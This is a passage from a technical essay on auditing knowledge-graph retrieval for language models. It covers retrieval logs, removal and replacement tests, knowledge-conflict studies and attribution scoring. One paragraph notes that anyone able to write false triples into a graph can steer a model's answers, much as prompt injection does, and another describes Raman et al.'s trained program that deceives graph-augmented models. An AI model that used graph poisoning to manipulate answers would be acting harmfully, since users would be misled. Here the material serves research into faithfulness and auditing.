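In Think-on-Graph, the model chooses where the search goes. The database lists every relation attached to the current entities, and the model scores them and keeps the top three. The database then looks up the entities those relations lead to, and the model picks three. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the search starts at Canberra and the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. After each round, the model rates whether the paths found so far are sufficient to answer the question. The search stops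 after three rounds at most, and if the model still rates the paths insufficient, it answers from what it learned in training.

A log of these choices can help an auditor trace a wrong answer to its source. Sun and colleagues traced a wrong answer about a baseball team's spring training stadium along the displayed path to a triple with the stadium's old name. Someone could then correct the triple. The log would help less if the model had skipped the right edge, because it would show only that the edge got a low score.

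People readily supply the missing reason. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024), which describes a later system, gives an example where the model drops the relation "place of birth" for a runner, and explains that a birthplace is unlikely to be relevant to a runner's performance. This reason is sensible, but it is the researchers' interpretation. The model may have dropped the relation for some other reason, such as the order of the options. The system can also select relations for all current entities in a single call, so that the model can consider them together. The choice for one entity may then depend on which others were in the prompt.

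Repeating the search may not give the same result. Sun and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.4 during exploration to get more varied choices. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it picks entities at random when it needs another round. An auditor can tell how those entities were picked, but the picks have nothing to do with the question.

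A rule that people can check can replace the model's choices, but it lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried BM25, a standard formula that scores text by the words it shares with a query. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions each from WebQSP and the harder CWQ, two test sets based on Freebase.

| Method of choosing edges and entities | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.8 | 76.2 |
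| SentenceBERT (vector similarity) | 51.7 | 66.3 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 51.4 | 58.7 |

BM25, the checkable formula, scored about 7 points lower than the language model on CWQ and more than 17 points lower on WebQSP. Vector similarity also did worse than the language model and is no easier to read, so on CWQ there was little reason to prefer it to BM25.

### A trained scorer

SubgraphRAG scores each candidate triple with a small neural network. The network takes text vectors for the question and for the triple's subject, relation and object. Li and colleagues add a directional distance encoding, which describes where the triple lies in relation to the entities in the question.

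The encoding is simple enough to calculate by hand. Dana Ruiz starts with the value 1 and all other entities with 0. In each round, an entity takes the average value of the entities with arrows pointing to it. Orrin Labs gets 1 after one round and Lyon gets 1 after two. If three more people work at Orrin Labs, the company's value drops to 1/4 and Lyon's does the same in the next round, so this method also depends on people unrelated to the question. A second calculation runs against the direction of the arrows.

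The network then combines the distances with the text vectors, and a person can no longer see how much each one counted. In the experiments, the system usually kept the 100 highest-scoring triples, an average of 2.3% of the candidates, which implies that it scored a few thousand candidates per question. An auditor could look up (Velt, based in, Turin) in the full list and find, for example, that it ranked 140th. Most of the other methods don't offer such a ranking, although it doesn't explain the score.

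A system that scores triples one at a time may keep (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon) but drop (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs), which leaves the model with a company's location and no stated connection to Dana. Li and colleagues chose to score triples individually because methods that can only retrieve whole paths miss evidence that doesn't form a path.

### Paths drawn after the choice

A system can also choose a fact by one method and then display a path that another method found. *GNN-RAG* (2024) describes a clear case. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, gives every node a probability of being the answer. The system keeps the most probable nodes, extracts the shortest paths to them from the entities in the question, and gives these paths to the language model as "reasoning paths".

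The path from Dana Ruiz through Orrin Labs to Lyon would accurately record what the language model received, but it would not show why the network gave Lyon a high probability, because the system looked for the path only after Lyon had qualified. If the graph also said that Dana was born in Lyon, the shortest path would be (Dana Ruiz, born in, Lyon), and it would look as if the system had confused her birthplace with her workplace. That might be what happened, or the network might have relied on her job.

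The same problem can enter through training. Li and colleagues had no record of which triples each training question needed, so they labeled as relevant the triples on the shortest paths between the question's entities and the known answer. With the birthplace in the graph, this method would label the birthplace as relevant to a question about Dana's workplace and the triple about her employer as irrelevant. SubgraphRAG won't necessarily reproduce such mistakes, since its network also learns from many other questions. On WebQSP, it found 88% of the triples on shortest paths and 87% of the triples that GPT-4o labeled as relevant. RoG, a path-based method, found 71% of the first set but only 39% of the second. GPT-4o's labels may be wrong too, but RoG's results show that a method can be good at finding shortest paths and still miss many triples that are labeled relevant by other means.

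Comparing the path a system took with an expected path doesn't reveal why the system chose it. For correctly answered questions, Sun and colleagues compared the relations that Think-on-Graph explored with those in the reference query. The relations were identical for 30% of the questions on average and completely different for 21%. Sun and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the system finds new routes to the answer. Some of these routes may be valid, but the overlap figures can't distinguish them from routes that simply accompanied an answer the model already knew.

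A better test is to delete an edge on the displayed path and run the retrieval again. If Lyon drops out of the results, the edge mattered; otherwise, the system had another way of reaching it. The test needs some care with PageRank, because deleting an edge also changes how the nodes at its ends divide their scores, which may move unrelated facts up or down.

### Facts left out

An auditor can check whether each retrieved triple belongs, but far more triples are left out, and the one that matters may have no score. If the model in Think-on-Graph rejects the relation "works at" in the first round, the system never looks up Dana's employer, so the log will not contain Lyon as a rejected candidate.

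Filtering paths before they reach a language model creates a similar gap. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) describes a system that compares the vectors of all the paths it has found with a vector made from the question, then has a language model choose among the best matches. A path that fails the vector comparison never reaches the model, so someone who reads only the model's prompts and replies would not know it existed.

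In the example, the triples about Velt could have gone missing in several ways, and each leaves its evidence in a different place.

| What happened to the triples about Velt | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| No link joined the two Ruiz nodes, so the search never reached Velt | The graph on that day and the list of seeds |
| They scored below the cut-off | The scores of rejected candidates |
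| A vector filter removed them before the model chose | The list of candidates before and after the filter |
| The model saw them and chose others | The full prompt and the reply |
| They qualified, but the text was too long | The list of results before and after shortening |

Researchers can measure omissions when a test set comes with answers. On CWQ, the 100 triples SubgraphRAG retrieved missed about 9% of the correct answer entities on average, and about 26% for questions that needed three or more steps. When Li and colleagues trained the scorer on WebQSP and tested it on CWQ, it missed about 23%. HippoRAG's top five passages for MuSiQue questions contained about 52% of the passages needed, compared with 49% for the same text encoder without a graph. In ordinary use nobody has a list of what the system should have found, so these rates give an auditor reason to suspect omissions but don't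 identify the missing fact in any particular case.

Some systems try to prevent omissions by planning the search in advance. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break the question into short statements with blanks and turn them into a small graph that serves as a template. A person can read the template and notice that it specifies a birthplace instead of an employer. But when the system matches the template to the real graph, it adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the similarity score of any triple that a graph neural network has put on a guidance list. A triple on the list with a similarity of 0.4 would therefore beat one off the list with 0.85. Although the size of the bonus is published, an auditor can't see why the network put a particular triple on the list.

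### What a retrieval log needs

These methods suggest what a system should record for each question if an auditor is to reconstruct the selection later:

- the version of the graph, including similarity edges and any summaries used in the search
- the version of the search software and of the embedding model, with the search mode
- the seeds, meaning the keywords or entities taken from the question and the nodes they matched
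- the score of each retrieved fact and the rule for breaking ties
- the cut-off for this question and the length limit
- the rejected candidates, with their scores and the stage at which they dropped out
- the full prompts and replies wherever a language model made a choice, and the seed of any random number generator

Papers often include part of what an auditor needs. For its LightRAG comparison, *ConRAG* gives the embedding model, the databases, the hybrid mode and a limit of ten documents. Another researcher could use these details to set up a similar search. To explain why the system missed N4 on one day in October, an auditor would also need the graph from that day and the candidates for that question.

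An auditor could recalculate HippoRAG's score for any node years later from the graph, the seeds and the settings, so the log doesn't need to store every score. The log must record a language model's choices when they happen, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit, or the model may give a different result on a second run.

Rejected candidate facts will often include personal data, such as the jobs of people nobody asked about. If the log stores the facts' identifiers instead of their text, it no longer leads to a fact once the operator erases it from the graph and its old versions. Stored full prompts contain the text itself, so the operator has to erase it there too.

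### Comparing retrievals over time

An auditor can compare logs from different dates to look for changes in what the system retrieves for the same question. In *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)*, Dorsey and Huggins (2026) propose a memory designed for such comparisons. The memory stores each experience as a small graph with its own nodes for time, source and interaction. People can inspect the part of the memory that the system recalls for a given question and compare it with parts recalled earlier.

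Dorsey and Huggins call this kind of interpretability "structural rather than procedural". It covers which concepts and relations the system recalled, but not how it selected them. They allow any recall method that meets a few conditions, such as returning only things already in the memory and leaving the memory unchanged, so two acceptable methods could give different results for the same question. The model is a proposal, with definitions and short proofs but no experiments, and they leave the choice of recall methods and their performance to later papers.

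One of their suggested measures compares a node's neighbourhood in two recalled subgraphs. If *A* and *B* are the neighbourhoods on the two dates, the difference is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose that on 10 September the system recalls Orrin Labs and Lyon within two steps of Dana Ruiz. In October, after correctly linking D. Ruiz to Dana, it also recalls Velt and Turin. The two neighbourhoods have two of four nodes in common, so the difference is 0.5. The auditor would see that something about Dana had changed and could look up the new source. Dorsey and Huggins also define each source's share of the recalled material. If N1, N2 and N3 contributed one statement each and N4 contributed two, N4's share would rise from zero to 2/5.

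If the system failed to link the two names, it would recall the same subgraph on both dates and the difference would be zero. Dorsey and Huggins prove that additions to memory don't affect the measure unless the system recalls them. They present this as an advantage, because the measure doesn't change every time the memory grows. But it is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for omissions, because the measure misses additions like N4, which the system stored but failed to recall.

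A difference above zero also has several possible causes. Dorsey and Huggins name changes in the memory, the context and the recall strategy, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. With a full log, the auditor can separate the effects of the memory and the strategy by running September's strategy on October's graph. If that search returns Velt, the new data were enough to produce the change. If it still returns only Orrin Labs and Lyon, the change in strategy was necessary.

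## Does the answer depend on the facts the model was given?

A complete retrieval log shows which triples about Dana Ruiz reached the model, but not whether they led it to write "Lyon". As in the KGCaRe example, the answer could have come from accompanying text or, for better-known people, from the model's training.

### A fact the model already knows

The fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw appears many times in the training data of large language models. If a system retrieves (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) from its graph and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer doesn't show whether the model used the retrieved fact or relied on its training. To find out, a tester has to change the facts in the model's input and keep everything else the same.

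| What the model receives | Answer if it relies on the graph | Answer if it relies on its weights |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| No triple about her birthplace | No answer, or a guess | Warsaw |
| (Marie Curie, born in, Oslo) | Oslo | Warsaw |
| (Marie Curie, dislikes, Warsaw) | No answer, or a guess | Warsaw |

The last three rows are a removal test, a replacement test and a small case of scrambling, in which the names stay but the relation no longer makes sense. Each leaves a question unanswered. If the model still answers "Warsaw" without the triple, the triple wasn't necessary, but it may still have raised the probability of that answer. If the model answers "Warsaw" despite the Oslo triple, it may not be using the graph at all, or it may use only triples that agree with what it learned in training. If it answers "Warsaw" from the scrambled triple,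 the answer may come from training, or the model may have copied the only city in its input.

Test results are easier to interpret when the facts are private. No model has learned about Dana Ruiz, so if a model writes "Lyon" with the two triples and declines to answer without them, its answer depended on the triples. But many standard test questions come from Wikipedia or Freebase, so the model may already know the answers.

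A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also measure smaller effects. If "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.90 without the triple and 0.99 with it, the triple influenced the model somewhat, even though the answer did not change.

### Graphs that lost their meaning

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) scrambled whole graphs. They tested models that were older and much smaller than today's. To answer commonsense questions, each model combined BERT, a network that reads text, with a second network that reads ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. The second network gave attention scores to paths in the graph, and developers presented the highest-scoring paths as explanations.

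Raman and colleagues trained each model on the original graph and froze it. They then altered every edge in the graph and tested the model again. Four of their methods for altering the edges were simple rules. The fifth was a program trained by reinforcement learning to replace relations with implausible ones, with a reward for keeping the model's predictions accurate. The table gives the accuracy of one model, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last row comes from a separate check in which they replaced the second network's output with zeros.

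| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a model that reads only text) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between random edges | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced by the least plausible ones | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges moved to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
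| Graph network's output set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, every simple rule removed the benefit of the graph, so the benefit there did depend on meaningful facts. The trained program preserved a little over half of it. On OpenBookQA, changing the graph made little difference. MHGRN scored 67.6 with ten edges left and 66.4 with no information from the graph. About three quarters of its six-point lead over the text-only model therefore didn't depend on any fact it read during the test. That part of the lead may have come from training with the graph or from the extra network itself. Whatever the cause, comparing a system that has a graph with one that doesn't can greatly overstate how much the stored facts contribute to the answers.

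Raman and colleagues conclude that such models don't use graphs as people do. The trained program supports this less strongly than it appears to, because its reward depended on the correct answers. It could have learned to use the relation labels as a code that helped the frozen model but meant nothing to a person. Its success proves that a model can be accurate with a meaningless graph, but it doesn't show how a model handles a normal graph with a few errors.

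The evidence from recommendation systems is clearer. Raman and colleagues tested two of them, KGCN and RippleNet, on films and music. Swapping relations between random edges changed the quality of the rankings by at most 0.01 points on a scale of 100. Deleting nearly all the edges lowered it by between 5 and 10 points. These systems needed connections between items but made no measurable use of the labels on those connections. If a site had explained a film recommendation by a path labelled "same director", changing the label to "same composer" would have had practically no effect on the rankings.

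Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily, for 30 questions it had answered correctly. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| | Makes sense | Relevant to the question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, original graph | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| CommonsenseQA, altered graph | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA, original graph | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA, altered graph | 0.20 | 0.10 |

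In one question, James decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal. The path in the original graph linked "print" to "handwritten" by the relation "antonym", which the raters found sensible and relevant. In the altered graph the relation was "not desires", which the raters rejected, although the model chose the right answer with both graphs.

The low relevance scores call for some caution. The raters saw a path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, and a path to a wrong answer will often look irrelevant. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly (a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

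### Current models and the answer path

Most current systems give the model triples as words, so results from the networks of 2020 may not apply to them. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports tests of six large language models on two sets of questions. The answer path consists of the triples needed to get from the question to the answer. When the researchers replaced all the triples outside the path with an equal number about an unrelated entity, the F1 score changed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the path, the models lost most of the improvement the graph had given.

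In the Dana Ruiz example, the path consists of the triple about her employer and the triple about the employer's city. If the example behaved like the average, the model would still write "Lyon" even if all the other triples were replaced with facts about a bakery.

This is direct evidence that current models use the triples they receive, which a displayed path cannot provide. But the result is an average over many questions, so a model could still answer some of them from memory. Removing the path also often removes the answer's name from the input. Accuracy could therefore fall because the model reasons from Dana to her employer to its city, or because it picks the most suitable city from a list. A scrambling test could distinguish the two by keeping "Lyon" in the input but breaking the connection, for example with (Orrin Labs, once advertised in, Lyon).

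The replacement result also suggests that showing the whole subgraph is a poor way to explain an answer. If a system shows 100 retrieved triples and the answer depended on two of them, the reader has to find those two. But a model can easily disregard material about an unrelated entity. Triples about Dana's previous employer, or about a second person called Ruiz, might affect the answer much more.

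The same experiments varied the grounding instruction, the sentence that tells the model how to use the triples. If researchers include this instruction only when the model has a graph, they can wrongly conclude that the graph hurts performance on questions that need several steps. This is probably because a model told to use only the triples declines to answer when the path is incomplete, while a model without the instruction can answer from memory. Including the instruction in both conditions creates a different problem, because a model told to use only the supplied facts can do little but decline when it receives none. A test of dependence should therefore report the exact instruction used in each condition.

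A model that depends on the facts it is given can answer wrongly when those facts are wrong. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* warns that models don't notice a wrong subgraph, so anyone who can write to the graph can influence the answers. Such an attack has a similar reach to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. But a false triple contains no instruction, so there is nothing suspicious to look for.

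Asking the model how confident it is won't reliably reveal the problem. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When to Trust* that ordinary graph retrieval systems often give answers with high confidence when the subgraph is incomplete or unreliable. Their remedy is to ask the question again with the added assumption that the previous answer was wrong, either because the retrieved material was poor or because the model misused it. They call these prompts counterfactual, but the graph stays the same. If the answer holds up under both prompts, the model has kept it despite two suggestions that it was wrong, but the test doesn't show whether the answer would change if a fact were removed.

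### When the facts contradict the model

Replacement tests that use well-known facts are called knowledge-conflict tests. Two recent ones edit text passages rather than triples, so they measure how often models follow written evidence in general.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, small by current standards. On two sets of questions, accuracy was 9.7% to 29.9% lower when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. The two main types of error were ignoring the passage in favor of the model's own knowledge, and following the passage but taking the wrong information from it. The table gives the share of each in percent.

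| Method | MuSiQue: ignored the passage | MuSiQue: misread the passage | SQuAD: ignored the passage | SQuAD: misread the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| A prompt that stresses the passage | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| A change in how the model picks words | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

Both remedies made the models follow the passage more often, but also misread it more often. With the change in word choice, the two types of error combined were more common than with ordinary retrieval.

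Zhang and colleagues improve results by having the model first write down its own knowledge about the question, then compare these statements with the passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. An auditor could use the statements to see where the model's knowledge conflicted with the source, although the model might have left out something that influenced its answer.

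*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) replaced names and numbers in passages with plausible false ones. With ordinary retrieval, four models of 7 or 8 billion weights gave the edited passage's answer to 58% to 78% of the questions, depending on the model and the test set. The remaining answers didn't all come from the models' memory, because the score requires an exact match and any other wrong answer also counts against the model.

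Their method, FIDES, runs the model twice for each word it writes, once with the passage and once without. It then combines the two scores for every possible next word:

final score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

Suppose the passage places Marie Curie's birth in Oslo. With the passage, the model gives "Warsaw" a score of 3 and "Oslo" 2, so it would write "Warsaw". Without the passage, the scores are 5 and 0. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 for "Warsaw" and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "Oslo", so the model writes "Oslo". FIDES sets α separately for each word, using a higher value where the passage changes the model's predictions and internal state a lot. This tends to happen at names and numbers.

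On a model with 70 billion weights, FIDES raised the share of answers that follow the passage to between 92% and 94%. Yu and colleagues state that FIDES doesn't check whether the passage is true and "can faithfully follow wrong evidence".

Operators of a graph memory have to choose between these risks. A model that overrules bad triples with its own knowledge will sometimes correct an extraction error, but the trace from that answer to the graph will be misleading. The trace is more informative if the model always follows the graph, though the model then repeats every error in it. Always following the graph is usually preferable for private facts, since the model has no better knowledge of them.

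### Valid paths and correct citations

Some systems have the model write out a path through the graph as part of its reasoning. Without restrictions, the model can invent a step, such as (Orrin Labs, based in, Turin). *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) has the model first propose a sequence of relations, such as "works at" followed by "based in". A program then looks up matching paths in the graph, and the model answers from them.

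*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) restricts what the model can write. The system stores the available paths in a trie, a tree in which each branch is a permitted continuation. As the model writes a path, the system blocks any next piece that isn't on a branch. After "Dana Ruiz, works at", the model could only write "Orrin Labs". A second language model then writes the answer from several of these paths.

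This guarantees that every path exists in the graph, but not that the path is current, that it fits the question or that the answer came from it. If asked where Marie Curie was born, a model that can answer "Warsaw" without the graph could write any permitted path that ends there. If the graph also contained a triple about a laboratory she helped to found in Warsaw, a path through the laboratory would be just as valid as the one through her birthplace.

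The restriction can also hide a disagreement between the model's prediction and the graph. Suppose the model has read N4 as text and gives "Velt" a probability of 0.97 as Dana's employer and "Orrin Labs" 0.03. If no link joins the two Ruiz nodes, the system blocks "Velt" and rescales the remaining probabilities, so "Orrin Labs" rises from 0.03 to 1. The written path looks certain, although the model gave a different one a much higher probability. An auditor could detect this if the log recorded how much probability the system blocked at each step.

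A tester can check whether an answer depends on a written path by editing the path before the model writes the answer. If the tester changes the end of the path from Lyon to Turin and the model still answers "Lyon", the answer didn't depend on the path, or at least not on its last step.

Citations have the same weakness. When a model writes "Dana Ruiz works in Lyon" and adds the identifier of a triple, it generates the identifier in the same way as the rest of the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes two properties of citations. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a triple that happens to agree. An automatic check that the triple supports the sentence would pass this citation, but a removal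 test might not, because the answer would stay the same without the triple.

### Scoring facts by removing them

Removal tests can also run automatically on a single answer and give each fact a score. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice medical questions. It extracts a graph from medical articles, finds the shortest path between the entities in a question and has a language model turn that path into a paragraph for the model's input. To explain an answer, it removes one node, relation or triple at a time and counts how often the chosen option changes.

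One of the paper's examples describes a baby whose lungs were underdeveloped because missing kidneys had led to too little amniotic fluid. The task is to name this type of condition. In the retrieved path, underdeveloped lungs are a risk factor for persistent pulmonary hypertension in newborns, which has low amniotic fluid as a risk factor.

| Removed from the path | Chosen option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
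| The hypertension node | A sequence |
| The label "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole second triple, with that label | An association |

Based on these changes, the system reports to the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question. But the graph seems to have led the model away from the right answer, which is "a sequence" (doctors know the condition in the question as the Potter sequence). The path also contains no information about how to classify that condition, so the hypertension node may have influenced the answer but doesn't justify it.

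In the last two rows, removing one label changed the answer, but removing the whole triple that contained the label did not. Removing the label leaves two terms joined by an unlabelled dash, and the model may have reacted to the odd wording rather than the loss of a fact. It may also have rated the options almost equally, so that any small change could switch its answer. A tester can check for this by running the unchanged prompt several times and by rewording it without removing anything.

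The paragraph made from the path also guides a search for documents, so removing a fact can change which documents the system finds, and those documents may then change the answer. The score therefore measures the fact's effect on the whole system, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how much the model relies on the fact.

Balanos and colleagues compared the types of removal on questions from two medical test sets. Removing a triple had the largest effect in 57 of 128 examples from one set and 23 of 37 from the other. These counts appear to show which type mattered most in each example, not how often a removal changed the answer. Each explanation took about 20 calls to a language model, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an older method that removes words from retrieved text.

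*XGRAG* uses a similar procedure for free-text answers, where there are no options to compare. It turns the original answer and the answer after a removal into vectors and takes the difference as the importance of the removed component:

importance = 1 − similarity(original answer, answer after removal)

It then divides all scores by the highest one, so the top component always gets 1. If the strongest removal changed the answer by 0.02 and the next by 0.01, their final scores would be 1 and 0.5, the same as if the changes had been 0.8 and 0.4. A user who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the answer depended on the graph at all.

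The similarity measure can also mislead. "Dana Ruiz works in Lyon" and "Dana Ruiz works in Turin" share nearly all their words and can have very similar vectors, although they contradict each other. A longer sentence that still names Lyon might be scored as more different, making an irrelevant fact look important.

*XGRAG* reports explanations 14.81% better than those of RAG-Ex, a relative increase in F1 score from 0.54 to 0.62. In this comparison, XGRAG removes nodes and RAG-Ex removes words. When XGRAG removes edges instead, it scores 0.52, slightly below RAG-Ex.

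The score depends on reference labels, which are based on similarity to the model's answer. In the paper's example, the answer is that two characters set off to wash clothes, so a node called "Clothes" counts as important whether or not the model used it. A program that ranked components by their similarity to the answer would get a perfect score without removing any. If the graph said that Dana was born in Lyon, that fact would resemble the answer "Dana Ruiz works in Lyon" more closely than her employer's address would. Because the labels reflect whether an explanation looks relevant, the score mainly tests plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

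*XGRAG* acknowledges that similarity may introduce biases and recommends labels from people. People would judge relevance better, but their labels can't establish faithfulness, just like the human ratings that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. A better check on faithfulness would use answers whose cause is known. Testers could plant an invented fact, confirm that the model gives the answer only when the fact is present, and see whether the method ranks that fact first.

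As further support, *XGRAG* reports that important nodes tend to be well connected. But removing a node also removes its edges, so the model loses more information when a node has more of them. This correlation would appear even if no single fact about a well-connected node had much influence.

### How two facts can both score zero

Suppose the model receives three facts: Dana Ruiz works at Orrin Labs, Orrin Labs is based in Lyon, and Orrin Labs has its headquarters in Lyon. If either fact about the city is removed, the model still answers "Lyon" because it has the other. Removing one fact at a time therefore gives both an importance of zero, although the model can't answer without at least one of them. How-provenance avoids this problem for database queries with a formula that lists each alternative way to reach the answer, but nobody can extract such a formula from a language model.

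The usual remedy is to remove facts in combination. One way to divide the credit among them is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is calculated by adding the facts one at a time in every possible order (six orders for three facts) and recording which fact first makes the answer possible in each.

| Fact | Importance when removed alone | Share of the credit over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz works at Orrin Labs | 1 | 4/6 |
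| Orrin Labs is based in Lyon | 0 | 1/6 |
| Orrin Labs has its headquarters in Lyon | 0 | 1/6 |

The shares are more sensible, but calculating them takes many calls to the model. Twenty facts have more than a million possible combinations, and each needs its own call, so in practice a tester would try only a sample. Removing whole nodes catches some of the same cases with fewer calls. For example, removing the Lyon node removes both facts about the city. This wouldn't help if the second route to the answer ran through other nodes.

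The same problem arises with Marie Curie's birthplace. The model's weights also store "Warsaw", and a tester can't remove it from them by editing the input. The triple therefore scores zero, even if the model would have relied on a similar triple for a less famous person. A low score on a removal test means that the answer didn't need the fact, given everything else available to the model.

### From triples to sentences

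An answer can depend on the right triple and still misstate it. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models describing small graphs in English. It compared two models trained for the task, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, with four general models given instructions and three examples. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with at least one faithfulness error, according to an automatic judge, for three of the general models.

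| Triples in the graph | T5-large | T5-Gemma2 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 mini | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 27.2 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 5.3 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 6 or 7 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 2.2 | 20.0 | 8.9 |

As the number of triples grew, errors rose steeply for the two specially trained models and much less for the general ones. The last row covers only 45 graphs, so its figures are unreliable. The specially trained models also left out more. At five triples, the judge found something missing in about a third of their descriptions, compared with 5% to 7% for the general models.

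These percentages depend on how the judge works. The judge is another language model that answers three yes-or-no questions about each description: whether the graph supports every stated fact, whether all names and numbers are right, and whether all relations are right and in the right direction. A "no" to any of them counts as an error. A second judge was more lenient and found roughly half as many errors for most of the general models.

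Priyanka and colleagues compared the judges with human annotation of 110 graphs. Both judges were good at finding altered names and reversed relations, but they found only one of twelve cases in which a model had added something plausible that the graph didn't contain. All nine faulty descriptions by Nemotron 3 Ultra had additions of this kind. T5-large had 14 faulty descriptions, and with so few cases the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The general models' low figures in the table therefore mainly show that they rarely alter names or reverse relations. Their additions could be growing with the size of the graph without the judges detecting it.

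The additions that the judges did catch elsewhere in the data mostly gave a relation a little extra meaning, such as changing "language" to "official language" or "largest city" to "county seat". In the same way, a model could turn (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) into a sentence saying that she works at the company's Lyon office. A removal test would correctly show that the sentence depends on the triple, although the triple doesn't mention an office. The graphs in this study had at most seven triples, far fewer than the 100 that SubgraphRAG usually passes to a model. Priyanka and colleagues expect all these errors to become more common as graphs get larger.

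## Are facts still readable once they enter the model as vectors?

The models that Priyanka and colleagues tested received their triples as words, so anyone could read the input. Other systems first convert the triples into vectors, lists of numbers that the model's layers can use directly. This saves space, but anyone inspecting the model's input would see only numbers instead of (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon). The operator normally keeps the original triples in a file that an auditor can read, but the auditor must still check whether the vectors carry the same facts and whether the model used them.

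### A memory with readable keys

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, presented an early language model with such a memory and called the memory interpretable. It holds 1.54 million triples from Wikidata, arranged as keys and values. A key is a subject with a relation, and its value is the set of matching objects, so the key (Charles Darwin, born in) leads to {United Kingdom}. The model answers a question in five steps:

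1. It reads the question, which ends in a blank, and computes a vector for the blank.
2. It compares this vector with the keys and picks the best match.
3. It averages the vectors of the objects under that key, giving more weight to those that fit the question.
4. It mixes this average with a vector based only on the wording of the question and its own training.
5. It answers with the entity whose vector best fits the mixture.

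The key chosen in step 2 is readable, and a log could show it to a user. The mixing in step 4 is harder to follow. If *c* is the vector from the context and *f* the vector from the memory, the mixture is

*q* = λ*c* + (1 − λ)*f*

The weight λ is the probability that the model assigns to the memory having no relevant fact. Suppose somebody has changed Marie Curie's birthplace in the memory to Oslo, and λ is 0.3, so the memory gets 70% of the weight. The context vector gives Warsaw a score of 10 and Oslo 2. The memory vector gives Oslo 6 and Warsaw 3, because the two capitals have similar vectors. The totals are 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 for Warsaw and 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 for Oslo. The model therefore answers "Warsaw", even though it found the right key and relied mostly on the memory.

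In one experiment, Verga and colleagues tested how much the model's answers depend on the memory. They removed every fact that directly linked a question's entities to its answer, both from the training text and from the memory. The model then correctly answered 38.7% of the trivia questions in FreebaseQA. Adding the missing facts to the memory, without retraining the model, raised accuracy to 48.0%.

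In the second experiment, Verga and colleagues replaced the answers to the test questions with plausible alternatives that contradicted the training text, and changed the memory to match. Only 30% of the model's answers matched the changed memory, compared with 56.5% in the closest comparable test with unaltered facts. They conclude that the model is "still largely able to answer these questions correctly", which overstates a score of 30%. They don't report how many of the other answers were the old ones, but they blame the conflict between the memory and what the model learned in training. An auditor could therefore find a corrected fact in the memory under a readable key even though the model usually answers something else.

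The key can also be misleading, because training counted a key as correct if its subject appeared in the text and its objects included the answer. As with SubgraphRAG's training labels, the key for a person's birthplace could therefore count as correct for a sentence about where that person worked, if both were in the same city.

### One knowledge token per triple

*KBLAM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add facts to an existing general-purpose model and applies it to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The system splits each triple into two pieces of text, such as "The location of Orrin Labs" and "Lyon". A sentence encoder turns each piece into 1,536 numbers, and trained adapters convert these into a key vector and a value vector for each of the model's attention layers. The paper calls the resulting pair a knowledge token.

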